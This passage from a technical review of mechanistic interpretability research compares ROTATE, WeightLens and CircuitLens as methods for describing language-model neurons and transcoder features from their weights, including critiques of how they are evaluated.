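ROTATE does best everywhere, but more than half of the Gemma channels fail. The autoencoders were trained to represent the residual stream rather than to decompose single neurons, so the comparison shows that ROTATE suits this task better, but doesn't show that its directions are better in general.

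A second test measured how much of a neuron's behaviour the channels cover. For each strongly activating text, Avrahamy and colleagues found the channel that best matched the residual stream. A judge then picked that channel's description from a list that also contained four descriptions from other neurons. The judge was correct 49% to 60% of the time with ROTATE and 36% to 49% with the autoencoder features, compared with 20% for guessing.

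Removing one channel at a time from the gate weights took the neuron's response close to zero on texts that matched the removed channel and left it almost unchanged on texts that matched other channels. Part of this result follows from the method, because a text counts as matching the channel that has the largest dot product with the stream, and removing a channel subtracts a multiple of that same dot product from the gate reading.

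Output weights need a different test, because an active neuron adds all of its output channels at once. Avrahamy and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method for getting a model to describe one of its own vectors in words. They gave the model a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeating words, inserted the scaled-up output weights in place of a word's vector, and let the model continue. They then removed one channel from the weights and repeated the test. The share of generated tokens that were among that channel's top 50 tokens fell by 87% to 90%. When they removed a different channel instead, the share rose by 14% to 24% on average, with large variation between cases.

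The model can therefore decode information about those words from the neuron's output weights. But the experiment puts the vector at the model's input, much larger than usual, and doesn't measure what the neuron promotes in ordinary text. The match with the vocabulary is also less surprising in Gemma than in Llama, because Gemma uses the same matrix for input and output, so a vector that scores highly for "wait" at the output resembles the model's input vector for "wait".

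### Why the raw list misses most channel tokens

ROTATE does more than sort the neuron's own top tokens into groups. Avrahamy and colleagues found that, for the gate weights of 20 Gemma neurons, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 of the raw projection. The remaining 2.9% were within the top 200, which is still far more than the 0.08% expected by chance.

Reading further down the raw list doesn't recover the channels either. When the researchers split the list into successive groups of 50 tokens and treated each group as a channel, only 10% of the groups passed the test with activating sentences, a lower share than in the random baseline.

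Projection is linear, so if a weight vector is a sum of channels, a token's raw score is the sum of its scores in each channel. A token that scores high in one channel can therefore be missing from the raw list if it scores low in the others. This may not matter for the gate weights, because a particular text can align the stream with one channel much more than with the rest. It matters more for the output weights, because the neuron always adds them as a whole and its direct contribution depends only on the raw scores. Later layers might still read a single channel's direction from the stream, but confirming this would require an intervention.

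### Comparing ROTATE with descriptions from activating texts

Avrahamy and colleagues also combined the channels into descriptions of whole neurons. They used 25 channels from the gate weights and 25 from the input weights, and wrote separate descriptions for positive and negative activations. The gate weights mostly determine whether the neuron responds, and the input weights determine the sign of its activation.

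They compared these with two kinds of description for 150 neurons in layers 12, 18 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first kind had been published by Choi and colleagues. The second was a combined baseline, generated by a model from 20 activating texts and the top projected tokens of the gate and input weights. A judge model received one activating text and two descriptions, and chose the description that better explained the activation. Each comparison ran twice, with the descriptions in the opposite order the second time, and a description won only if the judge chose it both times.

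ROTATE's largest advantage over the descriptions of Choi and colleagues was on texts ranked between 100 and 500 by activation, where it won 63% to 69% of the comparisons. Against the combined baseline, it was nearly tied on the 100 strongest texts from the same collection and did better on the lower-ranked texts and on text from a different collection. These results fit the idea that descriptions from the strongest activations miss what a neuron does at other times. However, ranks 100 to 500 are moderate only compared with the top 100, since rank 500 in a sample of two million tokens is still within the top 0.025%.

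The judge is instructed to let a description win if any one of its themes fits the text, and not to penalise it for the others, which favours descriptions that cover many themes. For neuron 6946 in layer 22, the combined baseline mentioned words about sleep and common function words. ROTATE's description covered sleep too, along with restarting, bursting, hanging and code for filtering arrays, and it won on a piece of C++ code. But for neuron 2241 in layer 18, a description about poetic forms beat ROTATE's long list, which included code, Slavic languages and coupons, on a text about prose poems. The contest had no texts on which the neuron was inactive, so descriptions were not penalised for being too broad.

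ROTATE finds its channels without any text, but the channel descriptions did use text. The model that described each channel was given the channel's top 50 tokens and up to five texts that strongly activated it. With 50 channels, a neuron's final description could draw on up to 250 texts, while the combined baseline had 20. Some of ROTATE's advantage may therefore come from using more texts, and more varied ones. Describing the channels from their tokens alone, or giving the baseline 250 varied texts, would help show how much.

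The researchers may also not have used the strongest version of the combined baseline. In a preliminary comparison on 20 neurons, a version that used only activating texts won 61.8% of its comparisons on negative activations, while the version they chose won 47.1%.

The comparison covers only what activates the neuron. The descriptions come from the gate and input weights, and the judge doesn't assess what the neuron promotes. The comparison is good evidence that weights can improve a description of the texts that activate a neuron, but it doesn't test how well the output weights describe the neuron's effect on the next token.

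### Descriptions that need no text collection

WeightLens, one of two methods that Golimblevskaia and colleagues introduce, needs neither a collection of texts nor a language model to write the description. It describes the features of a transcoder, a separately trained network that imitates an MLP layer with a larger number of units, few of which are active at once. Each feature has one vector that reads the stream and one that writes to it, much like a neuron's input and output weights. WeightLens works through the layers in order:

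1. It projects the reading vector onto the input embeddings and the writing vector onto the unembedding, and keeps tokens whose scores are at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations out, depending on the model.
2. It compares the reading vector with the writing vectors of features in earlier layers. When the match is unusually strong, the tokens that describe the earlier feature become candidates too.
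3. It runs the model on the candidate tokens and keeps those that activate the feature.

The last step catches results that pass the earlier thresholds by chance. If GPT-2's token scores followed a bell curve, one or two of the 50,257 would be more than 4 standard deviations above the mean by chance. The second step uses a threshold of only 3, which about 22 features in a layer of 16,000 would exceed by chance. WeightLens can't apply this check to the tokens that a feature promotes, so Golimblevskaia and colleagues treat those tokens as an optional part of the description.

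Many features have no such description. WeightLens found at least one confirmed token for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In the two newer models, the share was lowest in the middle layers, where most features depend on context. Features without a confirmed token also tended to get poor descriptions from activating texts, so they tend to be hard to describe from either weights or activations.

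When WeightLens produced a description, a language model could usually use it to write texts that activated the feature, at least as reliably as with descriptions based on activating texts. Descriptions based on activating texts did better on whether the feature was active only on texts that matched the description. This would be expected if a confirmed token does activate the feature but is not the only trigger. Both kinds of description poorly predicted how the feature affects the output.

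Even a correct list of a feature's triggers can miss its effect on the model's output. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe a feature in layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B that is active on "on" and on certain verbs, but whose main effect is to produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". They found this with their second method, CircuitLens, which measures the feature's contribution to the tokens that the model generates next.

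These results are for transcoder features, and the method may work less well on neurons. Transcoder training encourages each feature to have a single meaning and to be inactive most of the time. A neuron that responds weakly to many tokens would make the last step much less selective.

Language models may also be able to read weights as plain numbers. Willison (2026) reports that Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab found that GPT-6 Astra and other frontier models could interpret and edit a model's weights when given them as text. Willison got one of their examples to work with Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has 12,288 weights, few enough to fit in a prompt. But these weights relate to words only through an embedding or unembedding matrix with more than 500 million entries, so a projection would probably still be needed to find the words.

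Methods that describe neurons by tokens also miss functions that a list of tokens cannot express. Avrahamy and colleagues name two that ROTATE cannot capture: confidence regulation, which entropy neurons perform, and position processing. Activating texts can reveal the pattern of a neuron that tracks position if the describing model is given each activation's position in the text as well as the surrounding words.
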